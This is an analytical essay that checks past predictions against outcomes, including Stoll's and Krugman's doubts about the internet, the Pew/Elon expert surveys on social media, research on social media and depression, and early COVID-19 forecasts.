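| Online business lacks safe payment and salespeople | About a sixth of American retail sales now take place online | Failed |
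| Shops will not become obsolete | The other five sixths still take place offline | Held |
| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Schools still depend on teachers | Held |
| No network will change how government works | People file taxes and claim benefits online | Failed as worded |
| When nearly everyone shouts online, few listen | Noise and harassment became lasting problems | Held |
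| People will not telecommute in large numbers | Few did until 2020, and many have since | Depends on the date |
| Computer networks isolate people | Studies disagree | Unscored |

Many of Stoll's failed predictions began with accurate observations. He spent 15 minutes searching the web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found an eighth grader's biography, a broken game and a picture of a London monument. When a candidate in Westchester County, New York, put all his position papers on an online bulletin board, fewer than 30 voters logged in. Stoll's local mall may well have done more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month. His mistake was to treat the equipment and habits of 1995 as permanent. The search engine AltaVista appeared that December, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of the year, as The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’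 takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) recounts.

Stoll's long experience may even have misled him. According to *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018), he had formed his views on an internet of text and discussion groups, and his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published a few weeks after the essay, said little about the World Wide Web. Though known as a pessimist, Stoll was too optimistic about privacy in the book. He expected it to survive because information about people would remain obscure and expensive to uncover.

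Stoll's predictions about how people would behave online held up better. In 1993 the internet expert John Allen told Canadian television that online groups would have a sense of community that restrained their members. Two years later, Stoll saw harassment and anonymous threats in the same kind of discussion group. Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet’s greatest failure* pairs his complaint with an admission by Twitter co-founder Ev Williams, who had thought that letting everybody speak freely would automatically improve the world and concluded that he was wrong.

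Later reviewers have not always scored Stoll's predictions carefully. In 2017 *Newsweek* annotated the essay, writing "This fully happened" beside his doubts about telecommuting. That year only about 5% of American workers mostly worked from home, according to US Census Bureau surveys. The share reached about 18% in 2021, during the pandemic, so Stoll's doubts held up for a quarter of a century before proving wrong. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* credits him with predicting that the internet would die after 1996. The essay, which it reprints in full, contains no such prediction, and the forecast of a collapse in 1996 was Metcalfe's.

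Stoll's own verdict on the essay was harsher than the one in the table. He called it a "howler" in a 2010 comment, which Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later* reproduces. He explained that he had been trying to counter the many commentators who said the internet would solve everyone's problems. This explains his tone, and perhaps why he rejected modest forecasts, such as that people would buy books online, along with extravagant ones.

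### Krugman and the fax machine

In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in *Red Herring*, a technology magazine, that the internet's growth would slow drastically. He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

Krugman's reason for the first half of his prediction was a flaw in Metcalfe's law. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling a large network roughly quadruples them. Enthusiasts inferred that a network's value grows in the same way. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, so most of those connections are worth nothing.

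The objection to Metcalfe's law is sound, but the forecast of slowing growth does not follow from it. A person joins a network to reach a few dozen friends, some shops and some sources of information, and can ignore everybody else. In 2006 the network researchers Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also rejected Metcalfe's law, and proposed that value grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. Under that rule, going from one million users to two million multiplies the network's value by about 2.1, compared with 4 under Metcalfe's law. The value per user still rises slightly, so people have a reason to join. By the ITU's estimates, the number of users grew more than fivefold between 1998 and 2005.

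The second half of Krugman's forecast, which compared the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's, is harder to judge. In an email exchange in May 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the comparison extraordinary and suggested that Cisco, which made network equipment, was alone worth more on the stock market than the world's whole fax industry. Hanson (2000) replied in *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K* that Krugman was allowing himself a little hyperbole. Bostrom's doubt was reasonable, but share prices were weak evidence, because Cisco's shares soon lost more than three quarters of their value.

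Critics have continued to use stock-market values to judge the internet's effect on the economy. Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, who wrote in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth over $700 billion, more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of all but eighteen countries. This compares what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits with what a country produces in a single year. The internet made some companies very valuable, but their market value doesn't measure how much it added to the economy.

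Twenty-five years after his forecast, Krugman conceded that he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but argued that productivity figures support the sceptics. He compared 25-year growth rates of output per hour and of total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs, including capital. Neither showed a great boom after the rise of the internet. An earlier analysis of ten-year rates had shown a modest acceleration from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s.

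Krugman considered two replies. One is that the internet did raise productivity, but something else, such as a decline in construction, held productivity back. The other is that official statistics leave out free benefits, such as the concerts he streams on YouTube. He answered that the statistics also left out earlier benefits, such as cleaner air and the fall in infant mortality, and he doubted that the omissions had grown. He also asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine.

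This is a reasonable case that the internet did less for productivity than the great inventions of 1870 to 1940, but it does not justify the forecast, which compared the internet with the fax machine. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives the first half of the prediction no credit and calls the second half more interesting. That seems fair, but few economists today would put the internet's effect as low as the fax machine's, even if nobody has measured the fax machine's effect well enough to settle the matter.

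Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, also expected productivity to drop sharply that year, but it rose. He later admitted his mistake about the productivity boom (quoted in Econlib, 2014). He thought inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999, but consumer prices rose by 2.2% on average. His forecast that oil supplies would be disrupted or farm prices would rise sharply within twenty years held up, since food prices soared in 2007 and 2008. Chris Alden, co-founder of *Red Herring*, counted the rise in raw-material prices as the only successful prediction on the list (cited in Econlib, 2010).

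Krugman's own article contained good evidence against his view of computing. It discusses 100 innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third had happened, and those were mainly in information processing. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list again and found that under half had happened overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communication had. Krugman was therefore right that forecasters had expected too much of technology in general, but he predicted a slowdown in computing, where their optimism had been justified.

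His explanation of the fax forecast also changed. In 2013 he told *Business Insider* that it came from a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*'s centenary, written as if by somebody looking back from 2098. Snopes found that the piece, published in 1996, did not mention the fax machine. Krugman told Snopes that he did not remember the *Red Herring* article, must have written it quickly while thinking about the Asian financial crisis, and had confused it with the other piece. He added that he had been trying to provoke and got it wrong. Without the archived page, his mistaken account would have made the failed forecast seem like a joke.

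### Barlow's declaration

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 1990 to defend civil liberties online. In February 1996, after the United States passed a law against indecent material on the internet, he published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", in which he told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". Much of the text expresses aspirations, which cannot be scored as forecasts, but Barlow also made claims about what governments would be able to do.

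In "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996), John Perry Barlow wrote that governments had no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear. He accused seven countries, including China, France and the United States, of setting up guard posts at the borders of cyberspace, and predicted that these would keep ideas out only for a short time. These claims proved wrong. China built a system of filters that still blocks many foreign sites for most of its users. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi objects, and Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions soon afterwards.

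Barlow was right that people could copy and distribute any digital work at almost no cost, but wrong to conclude that property law would not apply. He overlooked that users, companies and cables all remain within some country's jurisdiction. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to stop its file exchange in 2001, although unauthorised copying continued and revenue from recorded music fell steeply. Even the law that had provoked Barlow lost its main provisions through government action, when the US Supreme Court struck them down in 1997.

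### Did the internet make people lonely?

Stoll's claim that computer networks isolate people was unusual among these judgments because researchers were already collecting data on it. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Internet Paradox* in 1998. They had given Pittsburgh families a computer, a telephone line and free internet access in exchange for permission to record how much each person used the internet. They recruited some families through teenagers in high-school journalism classes and others through adults on the boards of community organisations.

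Participants answered questionnaires before they went online and again one to two years later. The analysis covered the 169 people in 73 households who completed both. The researchers tested whether people who spent more time online had changed differently from those who spent less, after adjusting for how lonely, depressed or socially active they had been at the start. This was stronger evidence than a single survey, in which a link between internet use and loneliness might have meant only that lonely people used the internet more.

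Heavier internet use was associated with less conversation within the family, a smaller social circle, and more loneliness and depression. The researchers called this a paradox because people had used the internet largely to communicate, which usually does them good. The changes were small. The *New York Times*, which put the study on its front page, reported that each hour online per week was associated with a rise of about 1% on the depression scale and 0.4% on the loneliness scale, and with a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66.

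Kraut and colleagues suggested two explanations. Time online might replace time with other people, as time watching television had. Or people might be exchanging close relationships for weaker ones, since someone they had met online was less likely to live nearby, know their family or help in an emergency.

Critics pointed out that the study had no comparison group of families without internet access. Journalism students and board members may also have been unusually sociable, with social circles that were likely to shrink anyway. Teenagers, for example, lose touch with classmates when they leave school. This shrinkage could explain an average decline across the whole group, but does not by itself explain why heavier users declined more. A hidden difference between heavy and light users could explain that, and the study could not rule it out because it had not randomly assigned people to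 spend more or less time online.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), by Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, reported on 208 of the original participants after three years. The first analysis had covered only 169 because it required complete answers to both early questionnaires. The harmful effects it found had largely disappeared. In 1998 and 1999 the researchers also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, heavier internet use generally went with more social involvement and greater well-being, but also with more stress.

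The averages hid a pattern that Kraut and colleagues described as the rich getting richer. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. People who already had plenty of social support also benefited more than people with little.

"Internet Paradox Revisited" offered several reasons why the 1998 paper's result had not lasted. The original families might have become more skilled or selective as the novelty wore off. The internet had also changed between 1995 and 1999. Many more of a user's friends and relatives were online, and instant messaging made it easier to keep up with them. The second group had good results within about a year, which suggests that the change in the internet mattered more than long practice. But these people had bought their own equipment and may have differed from the first families in other ways, so the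 comparison is not conclusive. The 1998 paper may have been right about the internet of 1995, when a new user could reach many strangers but few friends.

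## What experts expected of social media between 2004 and 2012

Commentators in the 1990s each chose what to predict, so their forecasts are hard to compare. In 2004 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University began putting the same predictions to hundreds of technology experts and counting how many agreed. Facebook opened to Harvard students that year and had a billion users by the end of 2012, so the surveys record what experts expected of social media while it was growing.

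The first survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, grew out of Elon University's database of predictions made in the 1990s. In September 2004 the organisers emailed 24 questions to a list of experts and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues. The 1,286 people who had replied by November 1 included Vinton Cerf, Esther Dyson and Robert Metcalfe. About half of the respondents had been online since before 1993.

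### Larger networks and more trust

One statement in the 2004 survey predicted that by 2014 the internet would make people's social networks far larger than in the past, and that this would "enhance trust in society" because people would have more ways to check information about jobs, services and products. Respondents could agree, disagree, or "challenge" the prediction if they objected to its wording or general thrust. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* reports that 39% agreed, 20% disagreed, 27% challenged it and 15% did not answer.

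Many respondents accepted that people's social networks would grow, but not that trust would grow with them. Peter Shane, who had written on electronic democracy, thought networks would clearly grow, but doubted that trust would follow if the internet also spread untrustworthy information. The technology journalist Simson Garfinkel expected people to pick online acquaintances who shared their politics or religion, and thought this would harden radical views.

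A single vote can't capture an answer like Shane's. Suppose a respondent gave the claim about size an 80% chance and the claim about trust a 30% chance. The chance of both being true could not exceed 30%, so the respondent should have disagreed, and the survey would have grouped them with people who expected networks to shrink. The organisers layered their questions on purpose to provoke discussion, according to Elon University's *Prediction on social networks*. They received thoughtful comments, but the percentages are hard to score.

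Whether networks grew "far beyond" the traditional size depends on who counts as a member, as the computer scientist Peter Denning pointed out in his reply. A 2014 Pew survey found that the median adult Facebook user had 200 friends on the site. But a 2016 study by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that British users would turn to only about four people in a crisis. Susan Crawford, a law professor, had similarly expected in 2004 that networks would become livelier but that their closest parts would not grow, because a person can keep up with only about 150 people.

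The claim about trust failed, at least in the United States. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) report in *Americans' Trust in One Another* that 46% of American adults said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, compared with 34% in 2018 and again in 2023–24. Most of that decline came before 2004, so the pessimists in the survey can't be credited with predicting it. Since 2004 the figure has stayed close to a third, so trust neither rose as predicted nor collapsed as some respondents feared. Silver and colleagues list many possible causes of the long decline, including political polarisation, inequality and technology, but say they can't tell which of them mattered.

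### Eight predictions for 2020

Pew and Elon ran four more surveys between 2005 and 2011 that asked about life in 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the predictions and interviewed some of the people who had commented on them. They described what had happened since but gave no scores. In the last column below, we judge each prediction by a fairly strict reading of its wording.

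| Prediction for 2020 | Vote | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use has enhanced human intelligence | 81% agreed (2009–10) | Researchers have no agreed measure of such a change | Unscored |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed (2009–10) | Many services moved online, with mixed effects on responsiveness | Unscored |
| Tolerance has advanced significantly, in great part because of the internet | 56% disagreed (2007–08) | Acceptance of gay people rose, but hate crimes did not fall in the United States | Doubters mostly right |
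| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 57% disagreed (2005–06) | English stayed the commonest language of websites, and others flourished beside it | Doubters mostly right |
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile service at extremely low cost | 56% agreed (2005–06) | Mobile internet covered 93% of people, but prices varied enormously | Partly held |
| Few lines divide work from personal time, "and that's OK" | 56% agreed (2007–08) | The lines blurred, and people disagree about whether that is OK | Partly held |
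| Vivid virtual realities attract many users | Most agreed (2005–06) | They exist but remain outside the mainstream | Partly held |
| Western technology firms face penalties for helping autocrats block protesters | 51% agreed (2011) | No such norm took hold | Failed |

Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet research, called most of the experts' predictions "striking in their accuracy" in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), but the table shows a weaker record. The experts did best on tolerance and language, where the majority rejected the prediction. This was the easier side to take, because a prediction is false if any part of it is false. The statement about tolerance would have been false if tolerance had fallen, stayed the same, risen slightly, or risen a great deal for reasons unrelated to the internet.

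The statement about tolerance at least included measures of it, such as fewer hate crimes. The FBI counted about 7,800 hate-crime incidents in 2008 and about 8,300 in 2020. These figures are rough because many police forces report badly, but they show no decline. But Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% of Americans to 67% over the same period, a very large change for public opinion. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had doubted in 2007–08 that the internet would make people more tolerant, cited this change in her 2020 interview even though it counted against her general view.

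Whether English appears to have gained or lost ground online depends on the measure and the year. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows the English share of websites rising from 51% in January 2018 to 64% in January 2022, then falling to 49% in January 2026. The share of websites is also a poor guide to how people talk online, since a Chinese user may spend the day in a few large apps that hardly affect the count. Vogels and colleagues quote one estimate that about a quarter of internet users in 2020 spoke English online and a fifth spoke Chinese.

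David Clark, who helped design the internet, expected English to be the common language online while most people kept using their own languages. He explained in 2020 that it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. Like the best of Pool's telephone forecasters, he considered people's incentives as well as the technology.

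The prediction about institutions is harder to settle. Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government in 2025, but this is weak evidence against the 72% who had expected more responsive institutions, because an agency can answer letters faster while people trust it less. Trust had also fallen sharply long before social media, from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, when hardly anyone had used a computer network, according to surveys collected by Pew Research Center (2025).

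In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr argued in *The Atlantic* that easy searching and constant distraction were weakening his ability to concentrate. For the survey's prediction about intelligence, experts chose between "Carr was wrong" and "Carr was right". The often-quoted 81% comes from 371 people who regularly took part. *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, by Anderson and Rainie, reports that 76% of all 895 respondents sided against Carr. Many of them said that memory would get worse and the ability to find and combine information would get better. Whether that means more intelligence depends on how one weighs the two, which later evidence can't decide.

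### Reading the percentages

The respondents were not a representative sample of experts, since they had chosen to take part and many came through friends or Pew's mailing list. Pew Research Center's *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* describes them as "largely pro-technology". The media theorist Geert Lovink complained in 2006 that the organisers had consulted a narrow group whose answers were easy to predict (Lovink (2006), in *Pew*). His complaint was somewhat exaggerated, since Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* reports that about a quarter of that year's 742 respondents lived outside North America. Still, nobody can calculate a margin of error for such a sample, and a majority of 51% or 56% might have been a minority with different respondents.

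The surveys also did not ask respondents how confident they were, so nobody can measure the experts' calibration. If 56% of respondents reject a prediction, each of them might be almost certain that it is false or might think it about as likely to be true as false.

From 2009 the organisers made respondents choose between two opposite scenarios, with no middle option. The organisers cared more about the written explanations than the votes, so they warned respondents that some choices might be impossible. In a 2011 question on whether constant connection would help or harm young people's thinking, 55% chose the hopeful scenario and 42% the gloomy one. Many of the optimists said they were expressing a hope, not their best guess, so the true split was probably close to even, according to Pew Research Center's *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives*.

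The choice of predictions for the 2020 review also matters. The surveys of 2005–06, 2009–10 and 2011 alone contained 25 scenarios, and Vogels and colleagues do not explain why they picked these eight. They left out the question on young people's thinking and one from 2010 in which 85% of respondents expected to look back in 2020 and find that the internet had been mostly good for their friendships, marriages and other relationships (Pew Research Center). A follow-up to the 2010 question would have been simple, because respondents could have answered it about their own lives in 2020.

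### What the experts thought they had missed

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had written *The Atlantic*'s reply to Carr, told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. In the 2000s people talked about the internet mainly as a way to find information, a view that blogs and search engines encouraged. Futurists therefore treated it as a technology for thinking and asked whether it made people cleverer. Cascio later decided that interaction mattered more. People may waste an afternoon following links on Wikipedia, but they feel they have to respond to a quarrel on Facebook, where someone may have worded a message to provoke them.

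The surveys suggest that Cascio judged himself a little too harshly. In 2007–08, he answered a question about tolerance by writing that observing one's "enemies" often increases hostility, especially when somebody manipulates what people see (Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*). In the same survey, Philip Lu, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, expected social networking to connect isolated extremists with one another. In 2010, Larry Press, a professor in California, answered the question about intelligence by predicting that changes in emotion and personality would probably be greater than changes in intelligence.

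Some experts anticipated the emotional effects, but their comments did not affect the headline figures because the scenario they voted on was about intelligence. Whoever writes a survey question judges in advance what will be important, so a large majority can answer it sensibly and still direct attention to the wrong subject.

Boese correctly predicted that the internet would push people to extremes, but she underestimated how far this would go. She had studied online quarrels for her doctorate in 1998 and was very confident of the prediction in 2008. She had thought the effect depended on the distance between people who interact online but never meet, and was astonished that people came to live in separate realities offline too, which she blamed largely on partisan television. She also pointed out that in 2008 the personalised feed, in which software selects what each user sees, was not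 yet a powerful social force. Cascio regretted that when he and others welcomed the internet's ability to bring marginalised people together, they forgot that society excludes some groups because they are dangerous.

Hindsight bias may have affected these recollections, and the reviewers chose whom to interview, so the interviews are better evidence of what surprised the experts than of why they were wrong.

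### Shirky, Gladwell and Morozov on the Arab uprisings

The failed prediction about technology firms came from a survey sent out in August 2011, after revolts in Tunisia and Egypt the previous winter. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on January 14, 2011. Mass demonstrations began in Egypt on January 25, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11. Many journalists called these Facebook or Twitter revolutions. Three writers had set out their views on the subject just before the protests or as they began, and soon had to defend them.

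In "Small Change," published in *The New Yorker* in October 2010, Malcolm Gladwell argued that dangerous protest depends on strong personal ties, while Facebook and Twitter mostly connect acquaintances. His examples came from the American civil rights movement. The four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in North Carolina in 1960 were friends. Gladwell also cited the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register black voters. Those who persisted despite the violence were no more committed to the cause than those who dropped out, but they had more close friends in the campaign. Gladwell added that a network without leaders has trouble agreeing on a strategy and sticking to it.

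Clay Shirky, one of the doubters in the survey on tolerance, was more hopeful about politics. In "The Political Power of Social Media", published in *Foreign Affairs* around the turn of the year, he argued that social media lets large groups coordinate without a formal organisation and gives them what he called shared awareness, in which each person knows that many others are angry too. If an autocrat leaves the network open, critics can use it, but if he shuts it down, he may enrage people who had no interest in politics. Shirky listed protests in Belarus, Iran and Thailand that had failed despite good use of these tools, and he expected the main benefits to come over years and decades, as citizens got used to discussing public affairs.

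In *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, Evgeny Morozov, who grew up in Belarus, argued that Western politicians were wrong to assume that the internet favored democracy. He wrote that secret police could use a protester's list of Facebook friends to identify other dissidents, and that governments could use the same networks to spread propaganda and keep citizens entertained. After Mubarak fell, Morozov wrote in *The Guardian* that the online activists in Tunisia and Egypt had also known one another in person. He had seen some of them at workshops in Cairo in 2009.

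Gladwell and Shirky debated in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Gladwell wanted Shirky to show that the uprisings could not have happened without social media. Shirky answered that the new tools had let insurgents adopt new strategies, which had sometimes been crucial. The two were applying different tests, since a tool can make a revolt more likely without being necessary to it. The many revolutions before the internet therefore refute only the strongest version of Shirky's case, that revolts need social media.

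Research since then supports Shirky on how protests start. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson (2012) surveyed about a thousand people who had joined the demonstrations in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Nearly half had first heard of the protests face to face, 28% on Facebook, and hardly anyone on Twitter. People who used social media for general communication or for the protests were more likely to have attended on the first day, when it took the most courage. The survey included only protesters, though, and people inclined to protest may also have been inclined to go online for news.

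Better evidence of cause comes from Russia, where large protests followed the parliamentary election of December 2011. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, the Russian counterpart of Facebook. Its founder's fellow students in St Petersburg were among the first users and brought it to their home towns. The researchers therefore compared towns that had sent students to his university during his years there with towns that had sent them a little earlier or later. A 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 19%. VK did not make people more critical of the government on average, and if anything government support was higher where VK was more common. VK seems to have made it easier for discontented people to organise, which fits Shirky's argument. The finding on government support is consistent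 with Morozov's view that access to the internet would not turn people against their rulers.

Gladwell's claim about close ties holds up reasonably well, since so many people in Tahrir Square had learned of the protests in person. The Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access on January 28, and the crowds grew that day, which suggests that a revolt already under way can continue without the internet. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour (2014) argued that the shutdown helped the protesters, because people had to leave home to find out what was happening and gathered in more places. This matches the trap that Shirky had described for autocrats.

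Gladwell's argument looks strongest on what happened after Mubarak left. The young activists who had called the first protest had no party organisation, and the Muslim Brotherhood, which had spent decades building one, won the elections of 2011–12. The army removed the Brotherhood's president in 2013. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Tufekci argued that movements that grow quickly online often skip the tedious work by which earlier movements learned to make decisions together. She is more sympathetic to these movements than Gladwell was, but her diagnosis is close to his. That diagnosis is hard to test, because organised movements fail too, and Egypt's army might have defeated any civilian opponent.

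Morozov's warnings about governments have held up best. Anita Gohdes (2020) studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war that followed the 2011 uprising. Where the internet was more accessible, a larger share of the victims appeared to have been singled out rather than killed indiscriminately, as one would expect if the state used the network to find its opponents. In China, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract readers rather than argue with critics.

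So far, events in the Arab countries have mostly gone against Shirky's longer-term hope. Tunisia became a democracy, but President Kais Saied suspended its parliament in 2021 and has since ruled with few constraints. Syria, Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. Shirky spoke of decades and named no date, so it is too early to call that part of his argument a failure, but the long timeframe also makes it hard to prove wrong.

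### "Facebook depression"

In March 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report on social media and children by two of its members, Gwenn O'Keeffe and Kathleen Clarke-Pearson. They discussed many benefits, such as keeping in touch with friends and finding health information, and wrote at length about bullying and privacy. Newspapers focused on a short passage about "Facebook depression". The report attributed the idea to researchers and defined it as depression that develops when young people spend a lot of time on sites such as Facebook and then begin to show the usual symptoms.

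The passage included no estimate of how many children were affected or how much use was too much. It also left unclear whether heavy use caused the depression that followed it. The psychologist John Grohol objected within days that the sources cited for the term were weak. Jelenchick, Eickhoff and Moreno (2013) looked for the condition in 190 students at an American university by asking them repeatedly over a week what they were doing online. They found no link between time on social networks and depression. But their study was small and covered people aged 18 to 23, while the academy's warning had been about children and teenagers.

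Few of the experts whom Pew and Elon consulted shared the academy's concern. Some respondents to the 2010 question about relationships predicted that a lack of meaningful relationships would cause new forms of depression. The 2011 question about young people dealt with their attention and thinking and barely covered their moods. One respondent, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, already compared the worries about digital technology to earlier moral panics over new media.

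Young people's mental health then got worse. In the CDC's survey of American high-school students, the share who had felt persistently sad or hopeless in the past year rose from 28% in 2011 to 37% in 2019 and 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023. Among girls, it rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The rise began well before the pandemic, in the years when most teenagers got smartphones. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed phones and social media together, which he thinks deprived teenagers of sleep and time with friends. But many other things changed in those years, including how readily young people talk about distress, so we can't identify the cause from the timing alone.

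The strongest evidence for harm concerns Facebook's first years. The site opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' answers to a health survey before and after Facebook reached their campus, with colleges still without access as controls. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The evidence of cause is unusually good because students had little say over when the site reached their college. However, the students were young adults using a website on a computer, mostly before Facebook introduced its news feed.

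In more recent experiments, researchers have asked people to stop using social media. Allcott and colleagues (2025) had thousands of American adults give up Facebook or Instagram for about six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram, compared with people who gave up the sites for only a week. For teenagers, most of the evidence is still observational. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed almost 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten, and found that when a child's use of social media rose above its usual level, symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later. Symptoms did not predict later use, which is evidence against the idea that unhappy children simply go online more.

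Other studies of similar size found little or no evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years. They reported in early 2026 that heavier social media use did not lead to more anxiety or depression later. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. When they and their colleagues looked only at girls and social media, the link was several times larger, though it was only a correlation.

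Ferguson returned to the question in 2024 by combining 27 experiments, most of which had asked people to cut down on social media. The average effect on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed breaks of a day or so, during which people may miss the sites, with breaks of several weeks, which they found did help. A more basic problem is that such experiments test scattered individuals, while Haidt's theory is largely about what happens to the group. A teenager who leaves Instagram while every friend stays on it may become lonelier, even if the whole group would be happier without it.

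Part of the dispute is about what counts as a small effect. Suppose depression scores in a hypothetical population follow a bell curve, and 10% of people score above the cutoff for depression. If everyone's score worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, the estimate for early Facebook, that share would rise to about 11.6%, or roughly one-sixth more cases. Yet no individual would notice the change, and it would explain almost none of the variation between people. Researchers who call the effect trivial and those who call it a public-health problem may therefore agree about its size.

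Expert bodies have not settled the matter either. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that it can harm some of them. In 2025, Valerio Capraro and more than a hundred other researchers assessed 26 claims based on Haidt's work. Most agreed that heavy use can disturb sleep and is correlated with several problems, but considered the evidence for remedies such as age limits preliminary. Writing about trust the same year, Silver and colleagues noted that many critics dispute the claim that the internet harms young people's mental health.

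The academy's warning therefore remains unscored, as does the optimistic view that 85% of respondents held in 2010. "Facebook depression" can be checked only if it is read narrowly as a distinct disorder, and the standard diagnostic manuals do not recognise one. Australia may soon provide better evidence on the wider question. Since December 2025 it has required the large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which removes whole groups of friends at once. But many teenagers will find ways around the law, and the platforms it covers have changed a great deal since the academy wrote about Facebook.

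## Early forecasts of COVID-19 infections and deaths

Governments counted COVID-19 deaths every day, so forecasts of the pandemic's size are easier to check than predictions about social media. Researchers began collecting numerical forecasts within weeks of the first outbreaks outside China. Unlike the respondents to Pew's surveys, many of these forecasters stated how sure they were, so their calibration can be checked as well as their accuracy.

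### What British experts and laypeople expected

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey from April 2020, about two weeks into Britain's first lockdown, in which 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople estimated four figures for the end of the year. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, seeking the kind of people journalists were calling for comment. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, and some belonged to more than one profession. The researchers also looked separately at the quarter of laypeople who had done best on a numeracy test.

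| Figure for December 31, 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

All three groups greatly underestimated the number of deaths. Britain's official toll passed the laypeople's median forecast for the end of the year on April 25 and the experts' on May 6. Recchia and colleagues also cite a German survey from mid-March, in which members of the public estimated how many Germans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Germany's toll passed their median estimate even faster, in 16 days.

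The experts' advantage over laypeople was small on deaths and large on everything else. Recchia and colleagues measured error as a ratio, so a forecast of a third of the true figure counts as just as wrong as a forecast of three times that figure. On deaths, the typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical layperson by 3.8. On infections, the factors were 3.2 and 25.5. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts did well on fatality rates because they knew of preliminary estimates. Laypeople may have been thinking of confirmed cases, which were much deadlier on average than infections overall because Britain was mostly testing people ill enough to be in hospital.

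The experts gave almost the same fatality rate for Britain as for the world. Later estimates put the British rate at more than twice the global rate, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people and Britain has a larger share of them. The experts were close on Britain, the country they knew best, but they seem to have allowed too little for most other populations being younger.

Recchia and colleagues had no direct count of infections, so they divided the death toll by an estimated fatality rate of 1.18%, which gives 6.4 million. The three British outcomes are therefore linked, and any error in the fatality rate also changes the number of infections.

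For each of the four figures, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated person would capture the true value in about three of the four ranges on average. Experts averaged 1.8, numerate laypeople 0.7 and laypeople as a whole 0.5. Experts did worst on British deaths, where 36% of their ranges contained the true value, and best on the British fatality rate, where 57% did.

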